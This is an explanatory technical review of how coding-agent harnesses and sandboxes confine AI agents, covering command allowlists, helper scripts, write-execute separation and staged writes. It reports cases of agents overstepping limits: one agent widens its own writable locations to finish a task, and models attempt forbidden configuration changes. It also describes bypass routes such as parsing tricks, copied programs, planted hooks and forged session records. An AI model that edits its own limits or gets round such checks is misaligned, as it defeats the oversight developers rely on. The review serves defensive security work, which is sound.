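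Under a read-only policy, the checkers allowed between 0.9% and 45.9% of 968 adversarial commands. Li built these commands to defeat the checkers, so the percentages don't predict how often a checker would wrongly allow an ordinary command, but they suggest that careful parsing helps. However, Mistral Vibe, which allowed the fewest adversarial commands, also sent 17% of harmless read-only commands for approval, compared with 2% for Roo Code, which allowed the most.

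Li also counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways around shell approval. Of these, 113 concerned OpenClaw and 58 ten mainstream coding agents. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Coding-Agenten* that advisories from mid-October 2026 show the same class of flaw in more than one product.

### Permitted programs that start other programs

Even a perfect parser would not solve a second problem, which is that many useful programs can start other programs. Some take the name of a helper program from an option, and others take it from an environment variable. A program used for inspection may also have an option that writes its output to a file, so a read-only policy that allows the program would also allow writing.

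The 55 commands that Li tried on Codex tested this, since the checkers and the shell read them the same way. Every checker allowed some, from 9 in Continue to 47 in Qwen Code. Mistral Vibe had 15 hand-written guards for particular programs and still allowed 20 of the commands. These results weigh against trying to list every dangerous option, because whoever writes the list has to know each program's manual as well as an attacker does.

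Some read-only Git commands can start helper programs named in a repository's Git settings. An "allow" rule for "git status" is therefore safe only if the agent can't change those settings, or if something checks them before Git runs.

Application control has the same weakness. Microsoft warns that attackers can use some legitimate programs, including PowerShell and the build tool MSBuild, to get around its controls, and recommends blocking these programs unless a business needs them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to adopt Microsoft's blocklist. In effect, this adds a blocklist to the allowlist. The blocklist helps less on a developer's machine, because developers need shells and build tools.

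OpenClaw tries to restrict what permitted programs can do. It lets a few simple text filters run without an allowlist entry, but only on data piped into them, and it refuses any arguments that look like files. OpenClaw warns users not to treat this list of filters as a general list of trusted programs. An ordinary allowlist entry can also limit a program to arguments that match a pattern. However, if another entry allows the same program by path alone, OpenClaw accepts other arguments too, so the restriction works only if the user removes the broader entry.

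### The OpenClaw allowlist and its repairs

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 OpenClaw security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The part of OpenClaw that decides which commands may run accounted for 77 of them, or 16%. It had the most advisories in February, but later fell behind the central message broker and the connections to messaging services. These totals partly reflect where researchers chose to look, so they don't measure how dangerous each part is.

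The more useful evidence comes from three allowlist flaws that OpenClaw's developers fixed separately within three days in February. In the first, OpenClaw and the shell parsed a command that continued over a line break differently, so OpenClaw did not detect another command nested inside it. The second affected program files that contain many tools and use the first argument to select one. When a user permanently approved one use of such a file, OpenClaw stored only the file's path, so the approval also covered the other tools, including a shell. In the third, OpenClaw checked for forbidden options by their full names, but the programs also accepted abbreviations.

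Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the mistaken assumption that a harness can tell what a command will do from its text alone. The effect depends on how the shell interprets the line, which tool the file selects and how that tool reads its options. They argue that the allowlist needs to interpret commands the way the shell and the programs will, and that a longer denylist wouldn't fix the problem.

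They propose a repair for each of the three flaws. OpenClaw should refuse any command that contains a line continuation. When one file contains several tools, it should identify which one is being run before applying a rule. It should also expand abbreviated options to their full names before checking them. As an alternative, they suggest starting permitted programs directly from a list of arguments, without a shell.

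The last proposal fixes the first flaw most thoroughly because it eliminates the second reading. It wouldn't fix the other two, which arise when a program interprets its own arguments, so a harness that starts programs directly must still account for what their options do.

Li's checker, ShellPlan, combines both ideas. It translates a limited subset of Bash into a plan, checks the plan and starts each program directly from it. For 20 common utilities, it accepts only options on an approved list and refers anything else to the user. It also inspects the repository's Git settings before running Git. None of its decisions can turn off a sandbox. ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack commands in Li's main test suites. Direct execution alone was not enough. An earlier prototype without the rules about options allowed 32 of the 55 commands that misused permitted programs.

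ShellPlan's strongest guarantee covers only the utilities whose options it checks. It doesn't cover test runners or build tools, which execute the project's own code. The agent that may test but not deploy therefore doesn't have this guarantee for its most important command, the test runner.

### Where lists are worth having

Command lists are much better at stopping mistakes than attacks. In 36 controls in Li's live trials, a rule or sandbox was supposed to stop a plainly forbidden action, and it did so every time. So a simple rule would probably catch an agent that misreads "ship the fix".

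The same list may do little against someone trying to get around it. In a separate benchmark with ten models, 62 of 90 attacks succeeded with no checker and 56 of 90 with Roo Code's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Roo Code's checker was one of the weakest in the study, so a better one might have stopped more. OpenClaw says its own approvals reduce the risk of accidental execution but don't make the filesystem read-only.

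Checking commands against a list is also fast. Roo Code's checker added about two milliseconds per task. Having a language model judge the commands added about six seconds but stopped far more attacks. A developer can write a rule without administrator rights, read it in a few seconds and test it before relying on it. Unlike file permissions, text rules can also distinguish between uses of one program, such as listing changes and pushing them.

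A refusal can also include an alternative for the agent to follow. A Codex rule can include a reason, which Codex may show when it rejects a command, and OpenAI advises using the reason to suggest an alternative. The reason in the rule for "deploy" could be an instruction to finish the tests and leave publishing to the developer. This might make the agent less likely to look for another way to publish.

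## Why can a helper script do what the agent may not?

A helper script is a file that the agent writes or alters and that another program then runs with the agent's authority. If the agent is permitted to run Python, for example, it can write the file from which Python reads its instructions. Python runs with the agent's identity, so the kernel gives it every right the agent has. A rule about the program's name therefore puts almost no limit on what the program will do. A command list likewise gives little control over a test runner, because most of what the runner does isn't in the command.

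If the agent adds a call to "deploy" to a test file, the call can run before the first test starts, because the test runner imports each test file and importing a Python file executes it. The harness's ban on "deploy" doesn't block the call, because the command that runs the tests hasn't changed.

Stricter checks on the command don't solve this. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) points out that a general interpreter accepts any program as an argument, so no check of its arguments can make it safe.

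### What the command leaves out

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *Agent Approval Laundering*. Suppose a rule receives the same information about two runs, but the developer would want to allow one and refuse the other. The rule must allow both with the same probability, even if it decides at random. It therefore cannot always be right, because that would require a probability of 1 for the first run and 0 for the second.

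If the harness checks only the command, it can't distinguish a test run before the test file was changed from one after. It then has to get more information, refuse both runs, refer both for review, or confine them so that the unwanted effect can't happen.

The researchers compared 111 approval records with traces of what ran to measure how much approvals leave out. They sorted effects into six broad classes, such as changing files and using the network. In 40 cases, the record omitted at least one class of effect that occurred. Adding general knowledge about the commands, such as that installing a package writes files, reduced this to 17. Adding information from the project's own files reduced it to 13, all in test cases the researchers had built. In 11 runs on public projects, the number of incomplete records fell from 10 to 2 and then to none.

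Reading a project's files before approving a command can therefore recover much of the missing information. But the classes are too broad for the developer's policy, because "network" covers both downloading a package and publishing to customers. The 40 gaps are also not proven mistakes, because the researchers could not fully establish for any of them that someone had approved the exact run in the trace.

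### Interpreters, build recipes, hooks and tool servers

Several kinds of program can act as helpers, and their rights depend on what starts them. The last column of this table assumes a developer has turned on Claude Code's optional sandbox, which confines the agent's shell commands and everything they start.

| Helper | Where its instructions are | What starts it | Its rights |
|---|---|---|---|
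| Interpreter | A script or test file | The agent's command | Those of a sandboxed command |
| Build recipe | A build file or package settings | A build or install command | Those of a sandboxed command |
| Git hook | Git's hooks directory or settings | A Git operation, such as a commit | Those of whoever runs Git |
| Harness hook | A script named in the harness settings | An event in the agent's session | The developer's full access |
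| Local tool server | The server's program and configuration | The harness | The developer's full access |

A build recipe lists the steps that turn source files into a finished program. The command that runs the recipe is usually short and contains none of those steps. Packages can add more steps. In one case that Zhang, Xia and colleagues recorded, a coding agent asked permission to install the packages for Vite, a web development tool. The approved command also ran a script that wrote a file in the workspace. Package managers normally run such scripts, and nobody had tampered with anything.

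A hook is a script that runs automatically at a fixed point, such as just before Git records a commit. It can stay in place after the agent's session ends, so a hook the agent installs today may run next week when the developer commits something by hand.

A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra tools, such as company database search. Most use a standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to its documentation, the harness starts a local server as a child process, which may run with the same privileges as the harness. Li and colleagues compare these servers to device drivers, which an operating system loads into its most trusted part. They add that a tool's description becomes part of the model's input, so it can contain instructions, and the server can change the description after installation.

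According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox, hooks and local tool servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The sandbox therefore blocks commands from writing to the files that define these hooks and servers.

A user can also create a more powerful helper by accident. Claude Code has a setting that exempts chosen commands from the sandbox. The setting checks the text of the whole command line, so a script that calls an exempt program doesn't match and stays in the sandbox. But Anthropic warns that if the exemption covers an interpreter, Claude can write a file and run it outside the sandbox.

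### Hardy's compiler

A helper with more rights than the agent raises a different problem, the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let Tymshare's compiler write to files in its own system directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

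Hardy considered several checks the compiler could make on the output file's name. It couldn't reject every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't reject every file in the system directory, since some users might have legitimate access to it. Rejecting the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until the administrators gave the compiler an extra right.

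Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory. When it opened a file, it could not specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Confused Deputy*, describe a Unix version in which the user passes a file descriptor, a handle to an already open file, instead of a file name. The user's own process has to open the file first, and the kernel would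 block it from opening the billing file.

### Which remedy fits which helper

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions. The user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result.

By this definition, the test runner in the example isn't a confused deputy. It has the same rights as the agent that starts it, so the first two conditions can't both be true. If both run under the developer's account, the kernel would have let the agent start "deploy" directly. Only the harness had a rule against it, and the helper script got around that rule without gaining any rights.

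The remedy for this kind of helper is to remove the agent's own right to run "deploy", for example by giving the agent a separate account without that right. A sandbox works the same way if it covers the agent's commands and every process they start, directly or indirectly, and blocks either "deploy" or the connection to the live servers.

A helper with greater rights than the agent needs a different remedy because it runs outside the agent's account or sandbox. The agent's test files become such a helper when the developer runs them from a personal terminal. Hardy would have called this a Trojan horse, the companion problem to the confused deputy, because the developer gives the code authority by running it. The developer can run the files under the agent's account instead, and can also keep the agent from writing files that programs with greater rights will run. Capabilities would help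 a compiler that writes to a file the user chooses, but it would still be unsafe to give an interpreter extra rights and have it run the agent's code, because the code could use those rights for anything they allow.

A helper that must act with greater rights than the agent has should give the agent few choices. It may also need to check which program is making the request. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes tool servers that connect many client programs to an outside service under one shared identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may skip the approval step for a malicious client using the same server, which can give the attacker access to the user's account there. The guidance requires such servers to get the user's consent separately for each client.

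Commey's experiments covered both kinds of helper. They included 21 scripted attacks that worked by running programs and 8 that planted a file for a tool outside the agent's confinement to use later. Against an allowlist alone, 18 of the 21 program-running attacks and all 8 file-planting attacks succeeded. Adding a sandbox like those in current coding agents reduced the 18 to 12 but stopped none of the file-planting attacks.

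Commey's system, which sends every file write and program start through a broker, let none of these 29 attacks succeed. It blocked three of the planted files and held the other five for a person to review. Commey designed both the attacks and the defence, so this result is weaker evidence than the ordinary sandbox's failure, which follows directly from where the planted files run.

### The harness as a deputy

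The harness also has greater rights than the commands it confines. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* applies Hardy's description of a program with two masters to the harness. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever web page, file or tool description the agent last read. The paper treats serving both as a structural fault that better model behaviour can't remove.

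Dividing the harness into parts with different rights would limit the damage from a mistake in any one of them. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found no such division in local agents like OpenClaw. The parts that build the prompt, read the model's reply, load add-ons, start tools and check permissions all run with the same rights on the user's machine. A model might correctly refuse a dangerous request, but a fault in the code that reads its reply could lose the refusal. An add-on's setup code might also run before the permission check.

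The researchers used 229 of OpenClaw's past security advisories to write rules for two programs that search source code for likely flaws, then tested the rules on 217 later advisories. With the new rules, one program flagged a file involved in the flaw for 67% of the later advisories, up from 22%. The other did so for 75%, up from 14%. On the current OpenClaw code, however, only 6 of 50 sampled warnings matched the kind of flaw the rule was meant to find.

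Incomplete denylists were among the hardest flaws to detect. Even with the new rules, the two programs flagged only 6 and 8 of 16 such cases, because a list with a missing entry looks like any other list. The tests covered only OpenClaw and didn't measure how often a fault in one part gave an attacker control of another. But the harness's design lacks internal boundaries, so an attacker could use any part of it to act with the user's full authority.

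### A compiler that may read what the agent may not

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a case in which a helper needs a permission that the agent must not have. Roy uses Claude Code to work on a program that simulates fluid flow. The agent edits the code, builds it and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Some of the source files contain a research group's own models of materials and chemical reactions, which may be unpublished or under licence. If the agent reads these files, their contents go into a transcript that leaves the machine. But the program won't build unless the compiler reads them.

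Removing the agent account's permission to read protected files would break the build, because the compiler runs under the same account as a child of the agent's shell. The compiler's reads differ from the agent's own only in their purpose and in where the contents go. Roy makes one exception for ordinary build output, since an error message may quote a line from a protected file.

Roy examined four mechanisms and found that none of the three that are enforced can base a rule on which program is reading a file. A container sets the agent's account and the directories it can reach, but the protected files have to be in one of those directories. The harness's permission rules match command text and paths, and its sandbox matches paths. The fourth mechanism, an instruction file, can state the whole rule, but nothing enforces it.

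Roy then classified fifteen routes by which a protected file could reach the model. The container blocked none of them.

| Covered by | Number of routes | Kinds of route |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Reads by programs that the denylist names |
| Sandbox only | 7 | Interpreters, shell features, links and other ways to start a listed program |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The harness's own file-reading tool |
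| Neither | 5 | Build recipe, hook, tool server, compiler and version history |

The five uncovered routes all use programs that the rules already permit. Roy considers the compiler the most important because it has a mode that prints source code instead of compiling it. The compiler must be allowed to read the protected files for the build to work, so this mode can print them.

The table covers one configuration. Roy chose and classified the routes alone and tried only two of them. Both attempts used decoy files, and both were refused. The full table has 60 entries, one for each combination of route and mechanism. Four come directly from the rules in use, five from the vendor's documentation, and 21 from reasoning about the documentation and the shell. The other 30 are the same for every route because the container and the instruction file block nothing. The table therefore shows which kinds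 of route a mechanism can address, but not how often an attack would succeed.

The history of Roy's denylist shows more directly how much work such a list takes. Over five weeks, four revisions increased it from 14 rules to 488, 540, 556 and finally 586, all to protect the same directory and file. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The last added 30 rules but no new names, because 15 commands already on the list had been blocked from reading the directory but not the file. Roy now generates the rules from a single list of targets to prevent such gaps.

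The rules also blocked harmless work. In seven weeks of ordinary use, the harness refused 64 commands. Of these, 54 were composite commands that it refused in full because one part broke a rule. For example, an agent might try to delete an old build, configure a new one and compile it in a single line, and the rule against deletion would stop all three steps. Roy counted only four refusals that mainly concerned a protected file, though the sorting method makes that a minimum. The counts don't provide a rate of mistaken refusals, and they would probably be different for a project where people edit the protected files every day.

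Roy sets four requirements for a check that could enforce the rule:

1. It must act when a program opens the file. A command only names a program, and the file it will open may appear nowhere in the text.
2. Permission to read must not pass to other programs that the permitted reader starts.
3. The agent must not be able to obtain the permission by starting the permitted reader itself. Roy found no system that meets this requirement.
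4. The check must limit what the reader can return, because a compiler whose output the agent can see may read the file on the agent's behalf.

The third requirement would also matter if the developer let a release tool, but not the test runner, run "deploy", because the agent could start the release tool. The fourth requires more than controlling who can open a file, because even the finished simulation program contains numerical constants from the protected models. Roy offers no way to enforce it.

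These conclusions apply to an ordinary user who can't change the harness or the kernel's security policy. An administrator could use type enforcement to give the compiler and the agent different rights, though that alone wouldn't control the compiler's output. An ordinary user could run the build through a broker under a second account. The broker would have to filter the output, and a strict filter would remove the error messages the agent needs to fix its edits.

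The agent also must not be able to edit the build recipe or choose the compiler's options, because it could then make an apparently ordinary build print a protected file. In Roy's deployment, the recipe's only protection is a rule in the instruction file against editing it.

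## How must limits on writing and on running be combined?

A list of permitted programs fails if the agent can write the instructions that a permitted program follows. Roy's build recipe and the developer's test files are examples of such instructions. Write-execute separation would prevent this by forbidding the agent to run any file it can write, either directly or through an interpreter.

### When a list of programs is binding

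A list of permitted programs is binding only if the agent cannot create or change any file that a permitted program would run or read as instructions.

Any file in both sets can serve as a helper script, through which a permitted program can do whatever the agent's account can do.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because many interpreters also accept instructions on the command line or from another program's output, with no file involved. The two sets can also grow. An agent can usually add execute permission to a file it owns, and if it can write to a directory, it can create a file there under a name that a permitted program looks for. So the condition must hold for every W and X that the agent could bring about, not just for the files that exist when someone writes the rule.

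### Why a copy escapes a rule on the original

Suppose the agent can read "deploy" but can't execute it, and the workspace allows both writing and execution. The agent copies the contents of "deploy" into a new file in the workspace. It owns the new file, so it can give itself execute permission. When the agent runs the copy, the kernel checks only the copy's permissions.

To run a copy of a program, the agent needs read access to the original, write access elsewhere, and permission to execute files there. An administrator can prevent this by removing any one of these. Removing read access to "deploy" is the least disruptive choice, but it protects only that file. The agent could still download "deploy" if it is a public tool, or rewrite it if it is simple enough. Blocking execution wherever the agent can write prevents it from running a copied, downloaded or rewritten version, at least for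 programs that the kernel runs directly.

A copy of a program isn't caught by the rule, but it has no extra permissions, so it still can't publish anything if only a broker holds the access key to the live servers.

### Which rights the agent can reach

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave a formal way to ask which rights a principal could eventually obtain. In their model, an access matrix changes when someone uses one of a fixed set of commands. Each command may first test whether certain rights are present. In their simplest example, commands let a process create a file and become its owner. The owner can then give any process, including itself, the right to read, write or execute the file, and can take those rights away.

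In this model, an agent running under the developer's account needs only one "confer" command to restore its execute right to "deploy". The table shows the rights the agent can reach without anyone else's help, in that case and under three stricter arrangements. In the last three rows, the agent has its own account, root owns "deploy" and the developer owns the harness settings.

| Arrangement | Original "deploy" | Copy of "deploy" | Program the agent writes | Harness settings |
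|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's account | read, write, execute | read, write, execute | read, write, execute | read, write |
| Own account, "deploy" readable | read | read, write, execute | read, write, execute | read |
| Own account, "deploy" unreadable | none | no copy possible | read, write, execute | read |
| As above, with full write-execute separation | none | no copy possible | read, write | read |

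In the last three rows, the agent can't gain the right to execute the original "deploy" unless root grants it. Only the "confer" command can add an execute right to an existing file, and only the file's owner can use it. Root owns "deploy", and no command transfers ownership of an existing file.

The second row shows a limit of this method. The matrix records rights to files but not their contents, so the agent can run an exact copy of "deploy" without ever gaining the right to execute "deploy" itself. Harrison and colleagues partly allowed for this by treating even a momentary read right as a possible leak, since a program could pass the data on while it had that right.

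A list of permitted programs holds only in the last row. The developer's narrower rule about "deploy" also holds in the third row, provided the agent either can't get an equivalent program elsewhere or can't access the servers' key.

### Why no general test for leaks exists

Real systems have many more ways to change rights. Set-user-ID programs, package managers and administrative services can all change them on request, and each acts as another command in the model. An administrator might therefore want a tool that can determine, for any such system, whether someone could gain a given right that they shouldn't have.

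Harrison and colleagues proved that no tool can determine for every system whether a starting matrix is safe for a given right. They call a matrix safe for a right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak, which happens when a command enters the right in a cell that didn't already contain it. Owners can always give rights away, so the researchers advise removing trusted principals from the matrix before checking whether it is safe.

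The answer depends on what the commands can do. The model has six basic operations: entering and deleting a right, creating and destroying a subject (an active party such as a process), and creating and destroying an object (such as a file).

| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Each performs exactly one basic operation | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete when the commands are part of the input, so large cases are probably impractical |
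| None creates a subject or object | Yes, but the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means exponential time |
| No restriction | No |

Even the ordinary command for creating a file breaks the first restriction, because it both creates the file and enters the ownership right. The researchers considered the case with this restriction too limited to describe interesting systems.

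They proved the last result by making the commands imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A chain of subjects represents the machine's tape, and rights represent the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will. They also imitated a universal Turing machine, which can run any other, to show that for some individual systems no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

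In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither changes the answers in the table. They corrected a proof in which Harrison and colleagues had wrongly assumed that commands for deleting rights or destroying objects could be ignored. They also noticed that the original definition counts a leak when one command deletes a right and another restores it. The developer's question is narrower. It asks whether an execute right could ever appear in the agent's cell for "deploy" if it wasn't there at the start. Tripunitara and Li showed that this is also undecidable in general.

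It is still possible to prove things about one particular system, as in the short argument about "deploy" above. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in 1976 whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. In practice, the agent should have few ways of changing permissions, because anyone who adds another has to check the whole proof again.

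### Non-executable mounts and interpreters

The simplest way to stop the agent from running its own programs is to mount the filesystem that holds its workspace with the noexec option. Mounting attaches a filesystem to the directory tree, and noexec makes the kernel refuse to execute any file on it, even if the agent sets the file's permission bits to allow execution. The administrator has to do the same for temporary directories and anywhere else the agent can write.

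Interpreters weaken this protection, as they do trusted path execution. A non-executable workspace stops a compiled copy of "deploy" from running but not a Python version, because the Python interpreter is on an executable filesystem.

Linux offers interpreters a kernel check that can close this gap. The check uses a flag called AT_EXECVE_CHECK, which Linus Torvalds merged in January 2025 for Linux 6.14, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*.

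Two settings called securebits determine what an interpreter should do. One restricts script files, and the other denies interactive commands, including those passed as an argument. The Linux kernel documentation describes all four combinations of these settings.

| Restrict files | Deny interactive commands | What the interpreter should do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run everything, though administrators can still log the checks | The default |
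| On | Off | Refuse scripts that fail the check, but accept commands | Partly restricted user sessions |
| Off | On | Run any script file, but refuse commands | Services whose scripts another mechanism verifies |
| On | On | Refuse both | Services that should run only trusted scripts |

The last combination suits an agent that should run only programs other people have approved. A container runtime or sandbox tool can turn on both settings before it starts the agent's commands, and should lock them so that the agent's processes can't turn them off.

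The check alone doesn't stop an agent from running scripts it writes, because an agent that owns a script can give it execute permission, and the script will then pass. If the script is on a non-executable mount, the check fails even if the script has execute permission, because the kernel would refuse to execute it there. The documentation also advises combining the settings with a system-wide policy under which no file is both writable and executable.

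The larger difficulty is that every permitted program that follows instructions from a file, including build tools and editors with macro languages, must help enforce the limits. Libraries need checking too, since a trusted program may load one that the agent wrote.

The restrictions are off by default partly for compatibility. The kernel commit message *exec* explains that many existing scripts don't have execute permission. Enforcing the check everywhere would stop them from running.

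### Read-only islands in the workspace

An agent's writable workspace often contains files that control other programs, such as Git settings and hooks, editor configuration and the harness's project settings. A sandbox can make these files read-only while leaving the rest of the workspace writable, as OpenAI's Windows sandbox does for ".git" and ".codex".

Ordinary file permissions aren't enough to protect a file when the agent can write to the surrounding directory. The sandbox has to protect the path itself, even when no file exists there yet. Otherwise, in a project with no settings file, the agent could create one.

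The list of files the agent may not change also has to be complete, which is hard when each new tool adds its own configuration file. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In some of them, an agent with free write access to its project had changed the editor's security settings.

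Islands also can't cover files that the agent has to edit for its work. If a developer asks it to add a dependency, for example, it has to change the file that controls the build, so that file stays in both W and X.

### The gap between checking and using a file

A hash check can also stop altered programs, but if the checker looks up a file by its path, the agent may be able to put a different file there after the check and before the program starts.

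The kernel documentation advises interpreters to open a file first and check the open file instead of its path, so that replacing the file at that path makes no difference. But an agent with write access could change the contents of the open file. A hash check is therefore reliable only if the agent can't write to the file from the moment the check begins. One solution is to copy the file to a place where the agent can't write, then check and run that copy.

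A hash is also useless if nobody compares it with the code that runs. In September 2026, the firm AIR Security disclosed that four major coding agents never checked that a plugin's files matched the reviewed version it was pinned to, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026).

### Files that hold the agent's own limits

A harness settings file is in effect a set of instructions for the harness, so an agent that can write to the file can delete a rule and may not need to get around it.

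In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues tested how well Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI protect both the settings and the workspace boundary. Every run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, the model gpt-6.1-sol decided what to do, and the researchers ran each of these tests five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container because a tool's output could be wrong. In one case, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

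In the workspace test, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the workspace, even those made through a symbolic link (a file that points to another path) or a path that went up through the parent directory. With approvals off, the file tools of the other two harnesses allowed writes outside the workspace, and so did the shell in all three.

In the settings test, which covered both project and user settings, each of the three agents succeeded in all five runs with approvals off. Gemini CLI also succeeded every time in an intermediate mode that the researchers call "edits". Five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%, but even one success shows that nothing in the harness reliably protected the file.

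Shell commands also bypassed rules about file tools in ordinary use. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 77 involved shell commands that got around a restriction on a built-in tool. People chose which incidents to report, so the count doesn't measure how often this happens.

Harnesses read other files that the agent can write. Text that an agent saved in its notes reappeared in the model's input in the next session under all three harnesses, and notes saved at user level appeared in every project. When Li and colleagues added a forged record to a saved session, all three harnesses loaded it as a user message in all 24 runs, as long as its format was correct. But the harnesses did not restore the old session's permission mode, so reopening a session didn't bring back looser permissions.

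### Prompts against a check on writing

*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) compares two ways to protect an agent's settings. It studies Dispach, an agent system that gives every agent a tool for changing its own configuration. One user asked an agent to create a file in the home directory, where the agent had no permission to write. The agent added the home directory to its list of writable locations and then created the file.

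Under the researchers' rule, an agent may change settings that grant abilities, such as which tools are on, but never those that set its limits. They enforced this with a "floor", a check inside the configuration tool that blocks changes to six protected settings from being saved. These settings control where the agent may write, who may send it messages, which network address it listens on, how callers authenticate, which commands it may not run, and whether it may write after reading untrusted content.

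They compared the floor with instructions in the prompt that forbade the same changes. One version of the instructions named the six settings, and another described the effects of changing them. Twelve test requests involved protected settings. Direct requests named the change, while indirect requests gave only a goal that the agent could achieve by changing a protected setting, such as letting the user reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network. Another six requests were for legitimate changes, to test whether the defences blocked ordinary work.

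The table shows how often the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, saved a forbidden change.

| Defence | Indirect requests | Direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Floor | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

With no defence, the model saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 cases. Each defensive prompt worked only when its wording matched the request. The prompt that named the settings stopped requests that used those names, but not requests that described a goal. The prompt that described effects had the opposite weakness. Combining the two prompts helped, but the model still saved some forbidden changes.

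With the floor in place, the main model and a smaller one attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases combined, and none was saved. The zero is unsurprising given the code, but the 65 attempts show that the models regularly ran into the check. In a separate test of malicious web pages, the researchers recorded no harmful actions, but the models hadn't attempted any, so the test provided no evidence about the defence.

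The floor had little effect on legitimate changes. The main model completed 22 of 35 with the floor and 21 of 36 with no defence. Many of the failures happened because the model didn't find the right setting.

The researchers got these numbers by repeating only six wordings of each kind of request, so 36 cases are much weaker evidence than 36 different requests would be. Dispach also had a fault that put the user's message in the wrong place after the model's first call in each turn, which may have affected some counts. The original incident didn't recur in 24 attempts with the main model. Still, the contrast between the two prompts is large, which fits the view that an instruction to the model can't serve as a reference monitor.

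The floor has an important gap for coding agents because it checks only changes made through the configuration tool, and an agent with a shell can edit the settings file directly. The floor also permits turning on the shell, because that counts as granting an ability. In a further test with 17 requests designed to get around the floor, the smaller model turned on the shell in five. Hossain and Mahmud state that anyone who relies on the floor must not give the agent a shell. A coding agent needs one, so the operating system must also protect its settings file, for example by running the agent's commands under a separate account.

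### Staging writes until someone approves them

X covers only files used by programs that the agent may start. Files that other people's programs will use later need similar protection. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research published in July 2026 in which trusted programs outside a sandbox acted on files that coding agents had written inside it.

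Staging is one way to keep such files apart without stopping the agent from writing. The agent sees its changes immediately, but programs outside its session still read the old files until the user accepts the new ones. If the agent adds a Git hook, for instance, the developer's own Git won't run it until the user accepts it.

Zhong and colleagues built a Linux filesystem called YoloFS that works this way. It puts new and changed files in a separate store and keeps a map from each path to its current contents. When the agent opens a file, YoloFS uses the stored version if there is one and the original if not. Deleting a file only marks it as absent in the map. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either commits them to the real filesystem or discards them, a choice the agent can't make.

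YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If a command did something unexpected, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS records these snapshots in a journal, so keeping many of them doesn't slow ordinary file operations.

Undoing a change doesn't help once the agent has read a secret, so YoloFS also has rules for individual paths. A rule can allow access, deny it, make a path read-only, or ask the user about every access or only about writes. The agent can't change these rules. Denying all access to "deploy" would stop the agent from running or copying it. However, none of the five kinds of rule lets an agent write to a file but not run it, so staging doesn't provide write-execute separation within the agent's own session.

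To evaluate YoloFS, the researchers created 11 small projects in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. In one, a command meant to check the code instead deleted source files. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS. Without it, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one task, where it decompiled the program and asked the user before continuing. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, but the changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

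One of those three involved a release script that copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code noticed the deletion but took it to be part of the release, so the files were safe only if the user noticed the problem. The experiment used an automated driver in place of a user, so it didn't test whether a real person would have noticed. Newer models might recognise more of these cases without help.

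On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced how often the user had to respond, from an average of 0.9 times per task to 0.4. Codex CLI also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. In a realistic programming workload, YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary Linux filesystem, except that committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

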